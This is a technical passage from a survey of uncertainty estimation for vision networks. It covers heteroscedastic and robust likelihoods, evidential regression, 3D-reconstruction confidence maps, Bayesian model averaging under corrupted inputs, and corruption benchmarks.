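The loss is heteroscedastic, meaning that the noise scale $\sigma$ varies with the input. Training doesn't require labels for the correct noise scales, because for a group of inputs that the network can't distinguish, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the network's root-mean-square error on them.

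Suppose the estimate for a hard image is off by 3 m. With $\sigma = 0.05$ m the loss is 1,797, and with $\sigma = 3$ m it is 1.6. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to the estimate, $|y-\mu|/\sigma^2$, falls from 1,200 to 0.33. The logarithmic term keeps the network from using a large noise scale for every image. For an easy image with an error of 5 cm, raising $\sigma$ from 5 cm to 3 m increases the loss from $-2.5$ to 1.1.

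The robust likelihoods in earlier sections set each weight from the residual, whereas here the network must predict $\sigma$ from the image alone. It can learn to give less weight to mirrors or distant objects, which it can recognise, but not to a labelling error that is not visible in the image, unless it memorises that image.

David Nix and Andreas Weigend trained a network this way in 1994. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied the method to deep networks that label every pixel. Its experiments used the Laplace version of the loss, $|y-\mu|/s + \log s$. On Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-scanned depths, predicting the noise lowered the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but left the root-mean-square error at 3.9 m. The predicted noise was largest for distant points, reflective surfaces and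 the edges where one object hides another. Distant points contribute most to the root-mean-square error, so the network may have become more accurate on nearby points by giving distant ones less weight.

### Hard examples treated as noise

The loss can't distinguish a noisy label from a correct one that the network hasn't yet learned to predict. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. A network trained with squared error found the curve in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian likelihood, part of the curve was still missing after ten million. The failure develops in stages:

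1. The network first fits a nearly straight line and sets $\sigma$ to match the large errors.
2. It starts to fit one part of the curve better, so $\sigma$ shrinks there.
3. The smaller $\sigma$ strengthens the pull of that part. When $\sigma$ matches the size of the error, the pull is roughly 1 divided by the error, so the best-fitted points pull hardest.
4. The rest of the curve has so little weight that the network stops improving on it.

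If $\sigma$ is 0.01 in the well-fitted part and 0.3 elsewhere, an error of a given size counts 900 times as much in the well-fitted part.

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treat this factor as a constant when they compute the gradient. The pull becomes

$$\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary likelihood. With $\beta = 1$ the network learns its estimate as it would under squared error, but still learns a noise scale. They recommend starting at $\beta = 0.5$, which reduces the ratio from 900 to 30. The table gives some of their results, where lower error and higher log-likelihood are better.

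| Task | Measure | Gaussian, $\beta=0$ | Gaussian, $\beta=0.5$ | Student-t | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion of a sliding object | Error | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0155 | 0.0068 |
| | Log-likelihood | 7.97 | 9.28 | 11.30 | – |
| Handwritten digits | Error | 0.237 | 0.151 | 0.273 | – |
| | Log-likelihood | 2,116 | 2,220 | 4,291 | – |
| Indoor depth | Error | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | – | 0.3776 |
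| | Log-likelihood | −4.52 | −7.50 | – | – |

In the sliding-object task, the ordinary likelihood had given little weight to the physical interactions that mattered most. The weighted Gaussian cut the error there by two thirds. In depth estimation, the task closest to this report's subject, it barely reduced the error and made the log-likelihood worse. The Student-t had the best likelihoods where the team tested it, but its estimates were less accurate than the weighted Gaussian's. A designer who needs only an accurate estimate may do as well with squared error.

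### Wrong labels in the training data

Suppose the true noise scale is 5 cm, but a tenth of the depth labels are wrong by 1 m, half too large and half too small, and the images don't show which labels are wrong. The network's best estimate stays correct, but its fitted noise scale is larger than with clean labels, by a factor of 6.4 for a Gaussian, 3.4 for a Laplace distribution and 1.5 for a Student-t with $\nu=4$.

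In *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022) tested four methods on data with such outliers: a Gaussian network, an ensemble of Gaussian networks, a Laplace network and an evidential network (described below). They first replaced up to half of the data from a noisy sine curve with outliers. At 10% outliers, the estimates of the Gaussian network and the ensemble had already broken down, as had the evidential network's uncertainty. The Laplace network did best on both measures. It also changed least when they trained networks on 27,000 indoor images whose depth labels contained simulated sensor faults.

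These results agree with the calculation for the Gaussian and the Laplace, but Nair and colleagues did not test a Student-t. Seitzer and colleagues tested one, but they did not deliberately corrupt the labels. The calculation suggests that the Student-t would keep the noise scale closer to its clean value than the Laplace does.

*DeepGUM* (2018) uses the Gaussian-uniform mixture from the section on clutter. Training alternates between estimating which labels are outliers and updating the network with the rest. The paper tests the method on facial and fashion landmarks, age and head pose, and reports that it can withstand more than 50% outliers when they come from a uniform distribution. The mixture assumes that distribution, so the test favours the method. Like the other robust training losses, the method can't identify which new photographs are bad.

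### Evidential regression

A predicted noise scale describes how much the labels vary for a given kind of input. It doesn't include model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the network has learned the right function for those inputs. Kendall and Gal estimated model uncertainty by running the network 50 times with different units randomly switched off, which can take 50 times as long as a single run.

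Alexander Amini and colleagues proposed evidential regression in 2020 to get both quantities from one run. The network outputs four numbers, $m$, $k$, $a$ and $b$, which describe a distribution over the unknown mean and variance of the label:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \mathrm{InverseGamma}(a,b), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal N(m,\,\sigma^2/k).$$

The number $k$ acts as a count of earlier observations that support the estimate $m$. The expected noise variance is $b/(a-1)$, and the variance due to model uncertainty is $b/(k(a-1))$. For an unfamiliar input, $k$ should be small and the model uncertainty large.

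The difficulty is that the labels don't determine $k$. Averaging over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t likelihood with $2a$ degrees of freedom and squared scale

$$\frac{b\,(1+k)}{k\,a}.$$

A change in $b$ can therefore cancel a change in $k$. With $a = 3$, the three settings below assign the same likelihood to every possible label.

| $k$ | $b$ | Noise variance | Model variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
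| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The likelihood can determine the total but not the split, however much data the network trains on. Amini and colleagues add a penalty that grows with both the error and the evidence the network outputs, so the split depends on that penalty and on the details of training. Neither the likelihood nor the penalty determines $k$ for inputs unlike any in the training set.

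Nair and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images by applying the networks trained on indoor scenes to outdoor street scenes. Only the Laplace network's uncertainty clearly separated the two sets, and the evidential network's separated them least. This is one experiment with a small network, but it tests the ability that evidential regression is supposed to provide.

### Does predicted noise rise on unfamiliar inputs?

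The heteroscedastic loss does not specify $\sigma$ for inputs unlike the training data. Suppose depth errors in a training set are larger for dark photographs than for bright ones. A network can then learn to predict noise from darkness alone. Fog brightens a photograph and removes its contrast, so the network might output a smaller noise scale while its depth estimates get worse.

Kendall and Gal trained depth networks on Make3D and applied them to NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. The table gives the variances averaged over all pixels.

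| Training data | Test data | Predicted noise | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The predicted noise fell slightly on the unfamiliar images, while model uncertainty nearly doubled. Kendall and Gal conclude that only model uncertainty can reveal inputs unlike the training data. The depth results support this, with some caveats. The paper doesn't report the depth errors on NYUv2, so we can't tell how large the predicted noise should have been. Model uncertainty was also lower for the network trained on all the data when tested on unfamiliar images than for the network trained on a quarter of it when tested on familiar ones, so each network needs its own alarm threshold. In a similar test, with a network trained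 to label objects in street scenes, the measure of predicted noise rose from 0.111 on street scenes to 0.264 on indoor images.

Nair and colleagues tested the opposite shift, from indoor to outdoor scenes, and the Laplace network's uncertainty rose. Both results would make sense if the predicted noise increased mostly with apparent distance, which is greater outdoors, rather than with unfamiliarity.

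Predicted noise can reflect defects that are common in the training data. Hamilton and colleagues had a classifier of house numbers predict its own softmax temperature, which acts as a noise scale for class probabilities. The images with the highest temperatures were blurred, badly cropped or otherwise hard to read, but such images were a normal part of that dataset.

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) ran a broader test with networks that estimated a single number from each image, such as a cell count or the volume of a heart chamber. They adjusted each method's 90% intervals to contain exactly 90% of the true values on validation data, then measured how many true values the intervals contained on shifted test data.

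On synthetic images of cells with no shift, coverage stayed close to 90% for all five standard methods. When the training images showed 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, coverage fell to about 54% for a Gaussian network and 59% for an ensemble of five. If the test counts were evenly spread, about half of the test images had counts within the training range. If coverage on those images stayed at 90%, the Gaussian network's intervals contained the true count for fewer than one in five of the others. On real data, coverage ranged from 82–89% for satellite images from African countries not in the training data to 55–70% for most methods on tissue images from a different hospital.

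Gustafsson and colleagues also let the program reject inputs. Rejecting those with the highest predicted variance barely improved coverage. It worked better to reject images whose internal features were unusual compared with those of the training images. On the cell images, this raised coverage from 54% to 89%, but the program rejected nearly half of the inputs. The method helped much less on real images. For heart volumes, the program rejected 29% of the inputs, and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%.

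These shifts changed the range of answers, the hospital or the country, rather than adding fog or blur. They show that predicted noise can fail to rise when errors grow, but they don't show how often this happens with damaged images. A corruption that resembles a familiar defect, such as stronger blur, may well raise the predicted noise, while one that removes the features the network uses as signs of difficulty may lower it.

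### Confidence maps in 3D reconstruction

Recent networks reconstruct a 3D scene from several photographs in one pass and output a confidence $C$ for every pixel. Many of them follow DUSt3R, which uses the loss

$$C\,e - \alpha\log C,$$

where $e$ is the distance between the predicted and true 3D points and $\alpha$ is a constant. Substituting $s = \alpha/C$ turns this into $\alpha\,(e/s + \log s)$ plus a constant, which has the same form as the Laplace loss above. A confidence map is therefore a predicted noise scale turned upside down. The two are easy to confuse: *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) points out that the published description of VGGT, a widely used network of this kind, speaks of uncertainty maps, whereas its code outputs confidence, for which larger values mean less uncertainty.

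Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, converted the confidence of seven such networks into $s$ and compared it with the actual errors on 13 datasets. Within an image, the confidence ranked the errors fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.43, but the predicted size of the errors was off by a median factor of 2.4. The five networks trained on true 3D data were off by a median factor of 2.8, and they were overconfident in all 1,224 groups of pixels that failed the test. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the errors typically contained 71% for DUSt3R and 29% for MASt3R, a later network.

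MASt3R was most overconfident in its most confident group of pixels, where the errors were typically 15 times as large as predicted, compared with twice as large in the least confident group. Some reconstruction programs keep only the points above a fixed confidence. Others use the predicted scale to weight a depth estimate against other evidence, which is riskier because a scale 15 times too small gives a Gaussian measurement 225 times the weight it should have.

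Longer training wouldn't fix overconfidence on new scenes. Deng and colleagues trained a confidence output until it reached the optimum on its training scenes, and it was still overconfident on new ones. One network in the audit, StreamVGGT, had learned from another network's output instead of true 3D data. Its confidence was nearly calibrated for errors measured against that network's output, but far too high for errors measured against the true geometry. The predicted scale describes the residuals seen in training, which may differ from the errors that matter in use.

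Rescaling the confidence with a power law improved the median factor from 2.4 to 1.35 when the team fitted the law's two constants on other datasets. But even with constants fitted to the right dataset, coverage was off by more than five percentage points in two thirds of new scenes, so this correction can't adapt to one unusually bad scene.

*Trust It or Not* (2026) replaces MASt3R's confidence with an evidential output, on the grounds that the original has no probabilistic interpretation and can match the errors poorly under distribution shift. Deng and colleagues note that the reported gains, of 25% and 41% on two measures, are in ranking errors and do not show whether the uncertainty is the right size. Ranking can also improve without separating noise from model uncertainty.

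A network's internal features may contain better evidence of its mistakes than its confidence map does. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) ran VGGT on 903 difficult pairs of photographs, including pairs taken from very different viewpoints or in different seasons. VGGT got the relative camera position badly wrong for 35% of them. They then trained a linear classifier on VGGT's internal features to predict these failures and tested it on image categories absent from its training data.

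| Measure | VGGT's confidence | Classifier on internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a failure as less reliable than a success, all pairs | 79.7% | 93.5% |
| The same, for the half of pairs with the highest confidence | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Failures among the half of pairs ranked most reliable | 12.4% | 3.8% |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the confidence map, which is trained on individual points and not the camera's position, but it is VGGT's only measure of reliability. For pairs that differed mainly in lighting, the classifier's ranking score was 92%, compared with 71% for the confidence map. The classifier also worked on two other datasets without retraining. It needs examples of known failures for training, and the study doesn't show that it would recognise failures caused by a new kind of sensor fault.

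### What augmentation adds

Adding simulated corruptions to the training images can give the network examples of those corruptions and make its estimates more accurate under them. The likelihood determines how the network represents the remaining errors.

Suppose half of the training photographs are clear, with depth errors of about 5 cm, and half have simulated fog, in which the best achievable error is 40 cm. A network trained with squared error can learn to estimate depth in fog, but its single noise scale would be 28.5 cm, which is too large for the clear images and too small for the foggy ones. A heteroscedastic network can learn both scales. If it were trained only on clear images, the same loss would provide no information about fog.

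The available evidence favours augmentation for accuracy. When Otstot and colleagues tested classifiers on corrupted images, augmentation helped far more than robust losses, but those losses didn't train the networks to predict noise. A fair comparison for depth prediction would train networks with and without the heteroscedastic loss, each with and without augmentation, and test them on a corruption left out of training. Kendall and Gal, Nair and colleagues, and Gustafsson and colleagues did not run that comparison.

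The two can also work against each other. Once the network predicts a standard deviation of 40 cm for fog and 5 cm for clear images, the Gaussian likelihood gives an error in fog only 1/64 of the weight of the same error in a clear image. Training then does little to reduce the errors in fog, even if the network could have learned to. With $\beta = 0.5$ the weight is 1/8, so the remedy of Seitzer and colleagues is worth trying with augmented data, despite its weak result on ordinary depth images.

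Under a corruption that nobody simulated, the network may keep predicting a scale of 5 cm while its error grows to 40 cm. A program that combines the network's output with other sensors should therefore use the predicted scale as the nominal scale of a heavy-tailed likelihood. A Student-t with a scale of 5 cm and $\nu = 4$ gives a 40 cm error a weight of only 0.07, provided the other sensors are good enough to reveal the disagreement.

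## Carrying input noise through a neural network

A network that predicts its noise scale can learn it only from the training data. Sometimes the designer knows how noisy the input is, because the sensor reports its error or an engineer has measured it. The program can then calculate how that noise affects the output.

### Noisy inputs flatten the fit

Ordinary regression assumes that the inputs are exact and all the error is in the labels. Errors-in-variables models drop this assumption. Suppose the true relation is $y = \beta x$ plus noise, but the program sees $\tilde x = x + u$, where $u$ is independent noise. With plenty of data, least squares gives the slope

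$$\hat\beta = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(u)}.$$

The noise widens the spread of the inputs without adding to their covariance with the labels, so the fitted line is too flat.

Suppose the distances in a training set have a standard deviation of 1 m and the range finder's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The true slope is 1, but the fit gives 0.8, so a reading 2 m above average leads to an estimate 1.6 m above average. This is the best linear estimate as long as the noise stays the same, because a long reading is partly long by chance. If the noise changes, 0.8 is no longer the best slope. The table gives the root-mean-square error in metres.

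| Sensor noise in use | Trained without noise (slope 1) | Trained with 0.5 m noise (slope 0.8) | Best slope for this noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 m | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.89 |

In the last row, both trained models have errors above 1 m, the error from ignoring the sensor and always predicting the average distance.

Input noise has a similar effect on a deep network, although the network has no single slope to flatten. Training with squared error makes the network predict the average label for each noisy input, which blurs any sharp change in the true relation. A statistician who knows the variance of the input noise can estimate the true $\beta$ by dividing the fitted slope by the factor above. A network could instead receive the noise level as an extra input and learn a different response for each level, provided the training data cover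 those levels.

### Propagating noise of a known size

For small input noise with covariance $\Sigma_{\text{in}}$, a first-order approximation gives the output covariance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} \approx J\,\Sigma_{\text{in}}\,J^\top,$$

where the Jacobian $J$ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each input. Suppose a network has learned to compute depth from a stereo pair as 40 divided by the disparity, the shift in pixels between the two images. A disparity error of half a pixel then causes a depth error of 5 cm at 2 m, but 1.25 m at 10 m.

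Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, use the same approximation to follow one particular corruption through a network. If the corruption shifts the outputs of layer $\ell-1$ by $g^{\ell-1}$, the next layer shifts by about

$$g^\ell \approx D^\ell\,W^\ell\,g^{\ell-1},$$

where $W^\ell$ holds the layer's weights and $D^\ell$ the slopes of its activation functions.

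Relying on these slopes can make the first-order method inaccurate. The common ReLU activation outputs $\max(0,h)$, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $h=0$. If the input to a unit has mean $-0.1$ and standard deviation 1, the method gives an output of exactly 0 with a standard deviation of 0. If the mean is $+0.1$ instead, it gives an output standard deviation of 1. The correct output standard deviations are 0.55 and 0.62, respectively.

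Layer-by-layer moment propagation avoids the jump. Jochen Gast and Stefan Roth used it in 2018 for what they called lightweight probabilistic networks. Each unit carries a mean and a variance instead of a single number:

1. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns means $\mu$ into $W\mu+b$. It multiplies the variances by the squared weights and adds them up.
2. A ReLU unit whose input is Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ has the mean output
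$$m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s),$$
where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A similar formula gives the variance.
3. The program treats the result as Gaussian again and passes it to the next layer.

In 2020, Antonio Loquercio and colleagues combined propagating input noise through the network with repeated runs in which units are randomly switched off, so that the total uncertainty also includes model uncertainty. Their method works on networks that are already trained.

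Step 1 treats the units as independent, although units in the same layer respond to the same noisy pixels. Suppose two units carry identical noise of variance $s^2$. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the noise cancels, but the method gives a variance of $2s^2$. If the next layer adds them, the true variance is $4s^2$, but the method still gives $2s^2$. The first-order formula handles such correlations correctly, but it needs the full covariance of the input noise, while moment propagation needs only a variance for each input.

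Neither method can account for noise that the designer left out. Both are exact for a network that averages the five wall readings, because that network is linear. With a noise scale of 5 cm, they return 2.602 m with a standard deviation of 0.022 m, the same overconfident answer that the Gaussian likelihood gave. If a separate fault detector raised the noise scale of the fifth reading to 3 m, the standard deviation would grow to a sensible 0.60 m, but the estimate would stay at 2.602 m, because propagation describes the effect of bad data on the output without reducing it.

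### Averaging over the weights

When nobody can specify the input noise, a popular suggestion is to average over many plausible networks. A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights $w$ and, after training on data $\mathcal D$, predicts with

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. They should disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so their average prediction should be less confident there. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes Bayesian models as more resistant to distribution shift, which is a common view.

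Most of the support for it comes from rough approximations, because the integral is far too hard to compute exactly. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when the approximation is good. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples of all the weights using gradients over the whole training set. Even a small convolutional network took about two hours on eight graphics processors.

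The starting point was an earlier result with a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. On clean images, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network, which uses the single most probable setting of the weights and is what ordinary training approximates. On the strongest "pixelate" corruption, which makes images blocky but still recognisable, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate and the MAP network 69%.

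The new experiments used smaller networks and found the same pattern. On MNIST handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, one Bayesian version's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, while a deep ensemble's stayed above 90%. (A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions.) On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks beat the ensemble on clean images but did worse than even a single MAP network on most corruptions, and their results were worst on noise.

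### Weights that the training data never constrain

The pixels in the corners of MNIST images are always black, with value 0. In a fully connected network, the weight on such a pixel always multiplies 0, so it has no effect on the training predictions or the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, that weight's posterior equals its prior.

The MAP network sets the weight to the prior's peak, which is normally zero. A posterior sample gives it a random value. This makes no difference until a corruption lights up the border. Suppose 100 always-black pixels rise to 0.5 and the weights have a prior variance of 1. Each hidden unit then receives an additional random term with a standard deviation of

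$$0.5\times\sqrt{100}\times 1 = 5,$$

while the MAP network ignores these pixels completely. (Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/100 on MNIST, which would reduce the term to 0.5 per unit.)

In a linear model, the random terms cancel when the program averages over many samples. The average prediction equals the MAP prediction and only the uncertainty grows, as a designer would want. With ReLU units, the random terms don't generally cancel. If a unit's input should be $-2$, its output should be 0, but a random term of standard deviation 5 in the input raises the average output to 1.15. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any they were fitted to.

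Black pixels are the simplest case of a wider problem. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the training data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Independent noise makes the two pixels differ, so the random difference between their weights affects the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training set. In a convolutional network, the sum has to be constant across all the image patches that the filters see. This explains why noise does so much damage to these networks, while shifting the whole image does little because the patches stay much the same.

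They tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along chosen directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most, the Bayesian and MAP networks lost accuracy at a similar rate. Along the 50 in which the images vary least, the Bayesian network lost accuracy but the MAP network hardly did. Results from very small training sets, which leave more directions unconstrained, also fit the explanation. With 50 training images, the Bayesian network scored 53.4% on ordinary test digits and the MAP network scored 66.4%, but with 1,000 images both scored about 90%.

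Two obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Heavy-tailed priors on the weights, including the Student-t, still did badly under noise, brightness and fog. A heavy-tailed prior leaves an unconstrained weight just as random. Raising the posterior to the 100th power to sharpen it helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

### A prior that follows the data

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to give the first layer's weights a small prior variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the prior is

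$$w \sim \mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I),$$

with a scale $\alpha$ and a small constant $\varepsilon$. The weight on an always-black pixel then has variance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the random term from the 100 pixels falls from 5 to 0.05. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, it made the Bayesian network competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy and calibration, although the Bayesian network still performed worse than the MAP network when the corruption reduced contrast.

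The first prior hardly helped with brightness or fog on MNIST, because these corruptions shift the average brightness. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights, which can push a whole layer of ReLU units to zero. With a second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero, the network matched or outperformed MAP on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and an edge-detection filter. The second prior corrects only this one failure, which had to be identified first.

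The data-covariance prior can also favour the wrong features. In one test, ten pixels indicated the correct digit in the training images but were uninformative in the test images. These pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. A fully connected network reached 87.0% accuracy with this prior, compared with 90.8% with the ordinary prior.

Researchers also disagree about what a network should do when an input that was constant in training starts to vary. The data-covariance prior makes the network ignore the change. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) argue in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* that the prediction should become more uncertain, since the network couldn't learn from the training data whether that input matters. Their prior depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. Ignoring the change seems right for a lit-up border,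 but more uncertainty is safer for a new kind of object, and the program can't determine from the training images which case it is in. In tests with blur and reduced contrast, Slavutsky and Blei's method was more accurate than three others that measure distance from the training data. However, a tenth of the training images already had the corruption, so the tests are weak evidence about unlisted corruptions.

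### Why rougher approximations do better

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is roughly a MAP network, with its unused weights near zero. Dropout also starts from one such network. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, after regularisation has shrunk the unused ones. Without the regularisation ordinarily used in training, unused weights stay at their starting values, which is harmless only if those values are small.

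Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, and the resulting inaccuracy can protect it. Suppose the weights of the two pixels that always match have prior variance 1, and the data fix their sum to within 0.1. In the true posterior, the difference between the weights has a standard deviation of 1.41. Independent Gaussians can't keep the sum narrow and the difference wide, so the method narrows both, and the difference gets a standard deviation of only 0.14. An always-black pixel involves only one weight, so the method reproduces that weight's prior and offers no protection.

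The table gives Izmailov and colleagues' accuracies, in per cent, for a fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

Mean-field inference is far better than accurate sampling under noise and brightness, but the two are equal under motion blur. Mean-field inference also outperforms MAP on brightness and stripes, so unconstrained weights do not fully explain the differences in robustness. The table shows that a better approximation to the posterior is not necessarily more robust.

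### Noise on the hidden units

Node-based Bayesian networks keep a single value for each weight and put the randomness on the units. The version that Trinh and colleagues found most effective multiplies each unit's signal by a random number before applying the activation function. Training fits the distribution of these multipliers along with the weights. Because there are far fewer units than weights, this takes far fewer random variables than making every weight random.

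The multipliers act like corruptions of the input. If a multiplier changes a unit's signal from 2 to 2.6, some change to the image might have had the same effect. To find such an image $x'$, Trinh and colleagues minimise

$$\tfrac12\bigl\|f_z(x)-\bar f(x')\bigr\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x'-x\|^2,$$

where $f_z$ is the network with one draw of the multipliers and $\bar f$ is its average output. The second term keeps the image close to the original. Since the network has to label each image correctly despite the multipliers, it learns to tolerate the corruptions they imply, and nobody has to list these beforehand.

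Ordinary variational training lets the spread of the multipliers shrink, so the training objective includes an extra term, weighted by $\gamma$, that rewards a wider distribution. This amounts to tempering the posterior with a power below 1, the opposite of the sharpening that Izmailov and colleagues tried. As $\gamma$ rises, performance on corrupted images improves and then gets worse. The best value is higher for more severe corruption, but high values reduce performance on clean images. The designer therefore still has to guess how severe the corruption will be when choosing $\gamma$.

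On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, node-based networks had lower error than a sampling method, a training method that seeks flat minima, and SWAG. On CIFAR-10, SWAG did best. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the node-based networks were less well calibrated than the others, but their calibration held up as corruption increased, while the others' deteriorated quickly.

### Does the finding hold for larger networks?

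Izmailov and colleagues expected their analysis to apply to deeper models but lacked the resources to test it on them. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) later supported the original result on CIFAR-10. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did poorly on corrupted images in that study, and so did a learned sampler that needs less computation and makes similar predictions. The learned sampler was competitive under mild corruption but had the lowest accuracy of all the methods under severe corruption, and deep ensembles beat it at every level.

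Sampling has since become feasible for larger networks. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, sampled the weights of a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters and a vision transformer with 22 million. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble. But these results are for ordinary test images, where Bayesian averaging already did well in 2021. The sampler also starts from trained networks, whose unused weights are near zero. If a run is too short for those weights to spread to the prior, the network may be robust for the same reason an ensemble is.

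Other recent work on corrupted images uses approximations or ensembles:

- *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) makes only the first and last layers probabilistic. Averaged over 15 corruptions at full strength, its method was more accurate than every alternative except deep ensembles.
- *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) adds a local approximation of the posterior around each ensemble member. This helped slightly on unfamiliar data, often at some cost on familiar data.
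- *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tests transformers on shifted versions of ImageNet. A deep ensemble averaged 57.1% over five levels of severity, and a cheaper ensemble made by pruning averaged 56.5%.

Ensembles perform best or nearly best in these comparisons, but this doesn't show how an accurate posterior for a large network would behave. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) still describes whether approximate Bayesian averaging makes networks more reliable under shift as unsettled. The mechanism doesn't depend on network size, because the constant directions come from the training images. Data augmentation could matter more, because adding noise to those images removes many of the constant directions, and Izmailov and colleagues trained all their networks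 without augmentation.

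## Testing the noise model and detecting its failure in use

Many of the tests so far used the kind of corruption the method was designed to handle. A robust likelihood should also handle faults its designers did not anticipate, and testing this requires corruptions that played no part in the design. No test can cover every fault, so a system in use also needs ways to detect when its noise model has failed.

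### A test procedure

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the available corruptions into families by physical cause, such as weather, optics, electronics and calibration. Use some families for design and keep the others for the final test.
2. Raise the strength of each corruption gradually from zero.
3. Corrupt one sensor at a time and leave the others clean.
4. Combine several corruptions.
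5. Run the new model and a plain Gaussian version on the same data, including clean data.

Withholding whole families of corruptions matters because a model tuned on one kind of pixel noise will often handle another kind too. Once the designer changes the model in response to the final test, the corruptions in that test no longer count as withheld.

The gradual increase in step 2 matters because the strongest corruption isn't always the most harmful. For example, testing the Gaussian-uniform mixture with only gross errors would miss its weakness against moderate ones.

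Faults can combine in too many ways to test them all. With five strengths for each fault, the 4,371 fault pairs of Possenti and colleagues become 109,275 conditions. A tester therefore has to sample combinations, ideally choosing each one about as often as it occurs in the real world.

Whether robustness is worth having depends on how much it lowers performance on clean data. The weights that Yang and colleagues added to diffusion posterior sampling lowered the score by 0.25 dB on clean data and raised it by 5.9 dB when there were outliers. If only the average score matters, the weights are worth using once more than about 4% of inputs contain outliers. For PnPDM, whose score fell more on clean data, the threshold is about 18%.

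### Corruption benchmarks

The best-known benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and compression, to ordinary photographs at five strengths. These corruptions were unfamiliar to networks trained on the clean ImageNet photographs, but many current models learn from billions of web images, which already include blurred, snowy and heavily compressed ones. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that such a model can handle an unfamiliar corruption.

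LAION-C, published in 2025, uses six distortions designed to be rare even in web-scale data. They were difficult for leading models, although the best models matched or beat the best human observers. But any published benchmark can end up in later training data. Faults specific to a machine's own sensors, such as a dead row of pixels, may make a better withheld test for that machine.

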